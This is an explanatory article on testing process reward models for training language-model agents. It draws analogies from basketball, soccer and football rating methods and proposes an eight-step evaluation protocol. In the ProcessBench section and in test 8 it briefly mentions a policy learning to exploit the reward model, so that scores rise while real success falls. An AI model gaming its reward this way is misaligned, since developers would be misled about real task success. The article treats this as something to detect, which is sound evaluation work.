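Here $p$ is the forecast, $\bar{o}_p$ is the share of successes among cases with that forecast, and $\bar{o}$ is the overall share. The first term is the calibration error. The second, called resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate likely successes from likely failures. Suppose half of all partial answers succeed. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. A scorer that forecasts 0.8 for one half and 0.2 for the other, matching their actual success rates, gets 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. If it forecasts 0.9 and 0.1 for the same two groups, it gets 0.17 because it is overconfident.

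Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful credit. A scorer that gave every step the model's average success rate on that question would be well calibrated, but every step would get zero credit because the score would never change. Developers should therefore compare a PRM with a baseline like this, and check the changes in the PRM's scores as well as the scores themselves.

The forecasts also have to cover games that the analyst didn't use for fitting, preferably later ones. *Dummy RAPM* (2026), which tests how plus-minus ratings should treat players who rarely play, fits its models to games from October to December. It then uses January and February to choose the settings and keeps March and April for the final test. If the test months had influenced the settings, the result would look better than it should.

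Even a large improvement can look small on such tests. Sill's ridge regression lowered the typical error in a game's predicted margin only from 12.01 to 11.47 points, probably because so much of a single game is luck. Zhou and Guan add that this wasn't a true forecast, because it used the line-ups and number of possessions from the games it was predicting.

### When players change teams

New games are a weak test of player ratings if the same players are still together. If Adams and Brown always shared the court, rating them 3 and 3 would give the same forecasts as rating them 6 and 0. When Adams joins another team, the two sets of ratings make different predictions.

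Paine (2009), in *Team Continuity, Part I*, objected to contests in which analysts compared their ratings by "predicting" a season that had already finished. Most teams keep their stars, and coaches usually give new players a familiar role, so almost any sensible rating does well. Paine proposed testing the ratings on teams that had changed a lot, such as the 2005 Orlando Magic, where players from the previous season's roster played only 10.6% of the minutes.

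Nylon Calculus' *What’s the best advanced stat?* (2019) ran such a test on NBA seasons from 1998 to 2018:

1. Take each player's rating per minute from the previous season.
2. Multiply it by the minutes he played in the new season, for whichever team he was on.
3. Add up the results for each team and convert them into a predicted average margin per game.
4. Compare the predicted and actual margins, grouping teams by how much of their core line-up had returned.

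When the core returned, predictions from the player efficiency rating (PER) and Win Shares, two popular ratings based on ordinary game statistics, were off by about 3 points per game. Both were much less accurate when the core changed. On those teams, PER was less accurate than a deliberately crude measure that used only a player's minutes and his team's results. Adjusted plus-minus also became less accurate, but much more gradually. The group with the most change had 225 teams, so a few odd seasons don't explain the pattern.

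PER was also one of the steadiest ratings from season to season, even for players who changed teams. A rating can therefore be stable and still credit the wrong player. Ben Taylor, the article's author, built the rating that did best on the reshuffled teams, so that result needs an independent check.

A Screaming Comes Across the Court's *2013 Retrodiction* (2013) reports a much smaller test, on the 30 teams of the 2012–13 season. Over the whole league, Win Shares had an error of 6.6 wins and a ridge-regression rating had an error of 6.7. For a team that gave half its minutes to new players, a fitted line puts the error at 8.4 wins for Win Shares and 7.6 for the ridge-regression rating. This evidence is weak, because the same line gives Win Shares a negative squared error on unchanged teams, which is impossible, and because PER did well that season, contrary to the larger study.

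Both tests use the minutes that players actually played, so the forecasts benefit from hindsight about who got injured. The tests also ignore ageing. Players don't change teams at random either, since a team may sign someone because he suits its style.

Soccer researchers have tested whether a player's figures stay similar after a transfer. In *Expected Possession Value of Control and Duel Actions* (2024), the typical error in forecasting one player rating was 0.039 for regular players who stayed at their club and 0.051 for those who changed both club and league. *Transfer Portal* (2022) forecast 13 statistics for 2,659 transferred players. By accounting for the clubs' styles and strength, it cut the mean squared error by 49% compared with assuming that each player's statistics would stay the same. These results show how much a player's figures depend on his team, but not who deserves credit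 for the team's results.

### Finding the first wrong step

The usual held-out test for a PRM is ProcessBench. If $a$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM picks the first wrong step, and $b$ is the share of flawless solutions that it accepts, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A PRM that accepts everything scores zero, because $a$ is zero. One that finds 40% of the errors and accepts 80% of the flawless solutions scores 0.53, or 53 on the usual scale. The PRMs that Jia and colleagues compared averaged between 28 and 40, but they learned without human step labels, so these scores aren't the limit of what a PRM can do.

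Even a perfect score would not show that a PRM's credit is right or that it would help in training. A PRM that gave 0.9 to every sound step and 0.1 to the first error would score 100, but it would rate restating "9 packs" as highly as making progress. The benchmark can also penalise an accurate state value. If a model corrects most of its own errors, an error might lower its chance of success only from 0.95 to 0.88. A PRM that reported 0.88 would be accurate but would fail to flag the error. And because the solutions are fixed, the test doesn't measure how the PRM will score the mistakes of the policy in training, or text that the policy has learned to write because the PRM scores it highly.

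Human labels are a further source of error. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* notes that the annotators for PRM800K had to agree with reference labels more than 75% of the time, which could leave up to a quarter of their labels wrong. Its own labels come from a planning program that can work out the shortest solution to a puzzle from any position:

| Action | Label |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules of the puzzle | 0 |
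| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Forces the solver to return to an earlier position | 0.5 |
| Is valid but not on any shortest route | 0.75 |
| Is on a shortest route | 1 |

These labels separate good steps from merely acceptable ones, which ProcessBench doesn't attempt. But a detour earns 0.75 whether it leaves a particular policy with a 95% or a 20% chance of finishing.

### Returning to the same state

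A good forecast doesn't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently. *Shooting for Fit* (2026) addresses a related problem by estimating how team-mates change the shots a basketball player takes. In two seasons held back from development, the estimated effects carried over to players who changed teams. For every team, the method also assembled a roster with a better predicted performance than the real one, with gains of 4.50 and 3.83 points per 100 possessions in the two seasons. Nobody played games with those rosters, so the predicted gains are untested.

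With a language model, a developer can sometimes make the change and see. Zhang defines the credit for an action as a difference between two averages:

$$\Delta = E\big[R(a) - R(a') \mid \text{same state before the action},\ a' \sim q,\ \rho\big]$$

Here $R(a)$ is the final reward after the action the model took, and $R(a')$ is the reward after an alternative drawn from a stated distribution $q$. The protocol $\rho$ specifies which policy continues after the action, for how long, which checker determines the result, and where the randomness comes from.

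Zhang shows that if a researcher restores the same state before each action and follows the same protocol afterwards, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$. This works because the action is the only systematic difference between the two sets of attempts. For example, suppose an agent succeeds in 30 of 50 continuations after editing one file and in 20 of 50 after editing another. The estimated effect of choosing the first file over the second is +0.20, with a standard error of about 0.10. Using the same random seeds for both sets may reduce the noise, but it doesn't change what the comparison estimates.

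The measured effect of an edit depends on the test protocol as well as on the alternative to which the edit is compared. If a much stronger model takes over after the edit, it may repair the program in both cases, and the measured effect may shrink to zero.

"The same state" also has to include everything that can affect the result. For a software agent, that includes the files, the running programs and any data the agent has changed on a server. Feeding the conversation back to the model restores none of these.

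### When a log can't even reveal the sign

A researcher can compare logged attempts in which the agent happened to act differently, without restoring the state. This works only if both actions occur in similar states and nothing missing from the log influenced both the choice and the result. Zhang shows with a small counterexample how badly the comparison can fail otherwise.

The story here is invented, but the structure is Zhang's. An agent fills in web forms. It sees a picture of each page, but the log keeps only the text, which is always the same. Half the pages are of type A and half of type B. The agent clicks "Save" on every A page and "Submit" on every B page, and it always succeeds. Two different websites could produce this log:

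| Page | What the log shows | First website | Second website |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Save" succeeded | "Save" works, "Submit" fails | Both work |
| B | "Submit" succeeded | Both work | "Submit" works, "Save" fails |
| Average effect of "Save" instead of "Submit" | Unknown | +0.5 | −0.5 |

On the first website, "Save" always works and "Submit" works half the time. On the second, it is the other way round. The logs are identical, so a researcher couldn't learn which button is better even from a million more attempts. The researcher could find out by going back to an A page and clicking "Submit" once.

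Football has a milder case. On fourth down, coaches can see how far their team needs to go, but the usual records round the distance. An inch, a foot and a yard all appear as "fourth and 1", and Baumer and colleagues say that distances of up to two yards do too. Suppose half of these plays need only inches and succeed 80% of the time, while the others succeed 50% of the time. If coaches go for it only when they need inches, the records will show an 80% success rate, but a team that went for it every time would succeed only 65% of the time. Baumer and colleagues report that an analysis using precise tracking data still found coaches too cautious, though earlier studies may have overstated how much.

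### The CA-ID Card

Zhang proposes that every claim about credit come with a short set of declarations, called a CA-ID Card. The right-hand column shows a completed card for the software agent.

| Field | What the researcher declares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and comparison | The action under test and the alternative | One turn, compared with a fresh turn from the same policy |
| State | What is the same before both actions, and what remains hidden | Files, running programs and conversation are the same; the model recalculates its stored results |
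| Source of the comparison | A real rerun, matched logs or a model's estimate | A real rerun from a saved copy of the agent's environment |
| What happens next | The policy, time limit, checker and randomness | The same policy, up to 60 more turns, hidden tests, new random seeds |
| Support and uncertainty | Whether both actions really occur, the number of repeats and the margin of error | 32 runs for each side, with intervals from resampling tasks |
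| Use in training | Where the credit enters the update | Added to GRPO's credit and compared with GRPO alone on the same budget |

The card also requires evidence that could refute the claim. For example, the conclusion should hold under other reasonable choices of unit and alternative, and an effect with the wrong sign counts against it. The card can't make a comparison valid, and Zhang says independent researchers haven't yet tried the card.

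### Does a more accurate scorer train a better policy?

The direct test of whether the credit helps is to train the same model with each method of assigning credit, keeping the tasks, number of attempts and computing budget the same. One run per method isn't enough. If the success rates of repeated runs of the same method have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a 3-point lead could easily be luck. With five runs of each method, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points.

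Few papers repeat the training to check their results. Zhang audited the full text of 42 papers that propose credit assignment methods and found that only 1 of the 15 on reasoning had repeated the training, compared with 9 of the 27 on agents. Another 7 of the 42 repeated only the evaluation, which measures how noisy the test is but not how much results vary between training runs. Half of the papers reported no uncertainty.

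Their comparisons were better in other ways. Of the 42 papers, 40 included a baseline that gives a whole attempt one credit, and 39 tested the credit method separately from the rest of the system. But only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget. The papers weren't a random sample, and a method may work even if its paper reports too little to show it. Still, a reader should be slow to believe a gain of one or two points from a single run.

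The evidence is mixed on whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. Liu and colleagues conclude from their survey that accuracy on the usual tests may not reflect how well a reward model works in reinforcement learning, or even how well it picks the best of several answers. They find that PRMs often beat outcome reward models at picking answers to multi-step problems, but the advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where rewarding only the outcome sometimes works better. They suggest that PRM scores are noisier, possibly because there are too few step labels, and therefore easier to exploit.

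A PRM's average accuracy on a benchmark can hide the errors that matter. Suppose 90% of the mistakes in a benchmark are slips in arithmetic and 10% are bad plans. One PRM catches every slip but is right about bad plans only half the time, no better than chance, so its accuracy is 95%. Another is right 85% of the time on both. If 80% of the policy's remaining mistakes are bad plans, the first PRM's accuracy on them falls to about 60%, while the second's stays at about 85%. The second would then probably train the policy better, despite its lower benchmark score.

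Whether more accurate scores improve the model also depends on how training uses them. Better value estimates helped in VinePPO, but Manvi and colleagues' improved critic made a real difference only when training relied on its estimates. Cheng and colleagues' PRM was equally accurate whether they added up its scores or took the lowest, yet only taking the lowest improved the model. So accuracy helps when training uses the scores heavily and sensibly, and developers can't learn from a benchmark whether a particular set-up does this.

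### A protocol for one PRM

The protocol below is a proposal, and no published study seems to have run all of it on one PRM. The imagined PRM scores every turn of a software-repair agent by estimating the chance that the finished program will pass a set of hidden tests. The developer wants to use the changes in its scores as credit. The tests run roughly from cheap to costly, and the thresholds are judgements that the developer should fix in advance. (A developer who doubts the training method itself could first try it on the running-total task, where the true values are known.)

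| Test | Data needed | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prediction | 200 new tasks with eight logged attempts each | The PRM's Brier score is no better than that of a baseline that knows only the turn number and how the task's other seven attempts ended |
| 2. Calibration | The same attempts | In some band of scores, the success rate differs from the average score by more than 0.10, and resampling tasks shows that chance is an unlikely reason |
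| 3. Finding errors | 300 of those attempts, in which programmers have marked the first harmful turn, if any | The PRM finds it no more often than a simple rule, such as picking the last edit before a test failed |
| 4. Repeating the scorer | Two more PRMs, trained with other seeds and resampled data | The PRMs disagree about particular turns as much as the turns differ from each other |
| 5. A different agent | 1,600 attempts by an agent that supplied none of the training data | The PRM loses its lead over the baseline from test 1 |
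| 6. Restored states | 100 turns with large predicted gains and 100 with large predicted losses, each with 32 reruns of the recorded turn and 32 of fresh alternatives | The first group doesn't clearly help on average, or the second doesn't clearly harm |
| 7. Matched training | Five runs each with the outcome reward alone, with the PRM's credit added, and with that credit shuffled among the turns of each attempt | The PRM's credit doesn't clearly beat both alternatives on new tasks |
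| 8. Longer training | The PRM version from test 7, run for three times as long | The PRM's scores keep rising while the success rate on the hidden tests falls |

Test 5 is the closest equivalent to a player changing teams. Some loss of accuracy is reasonable because state values differ between policies. A developer who plans to retrain the PRM throughout training can accept a larger loss than one who plans to keep it fixed.

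In test 6, every alternative run draws a fresh turn from the policy, so the comparison estimates the advantage, which the change in the PRM's score is supposed to measure. With 32 runs on each side, the standard error for one turn can be as large as 0.125, but for the average over 100 turns it is at most 0.0125. The test can therefore show whether the PRM's strongest judgements are right on average, though it is too imprecise to check any one of them.

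The shuffled credit in test 7 works like a placebo. It gives each attempt the same amount of credit as the PRM does but puts it on the wrong turns. If the agent learns just as well from it, the PRM's gain didn't come from finding the turns that mattered.

Running the tests in this order saves a lot of computing. If each training run makes 200 updates with eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, the 15 runs in test 7 need about 1.5 million attempts. Tests 1 to 6 need about 16,000, many of them only partial, plus programmers' time and the training of two more PRMs.

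A failed test is evidence only against the claim it tests. If the PRM passes test 6 but fails test 7, its scores may still be right about turns the agent already handles well, like the score for running the tests in the first table. If it fails test 1 but passes tests 7 and 8, it is still a useful training signal, like the bonus for opening files, but the developer shouldn't use its scores to explain which turn ruined a particular repair.
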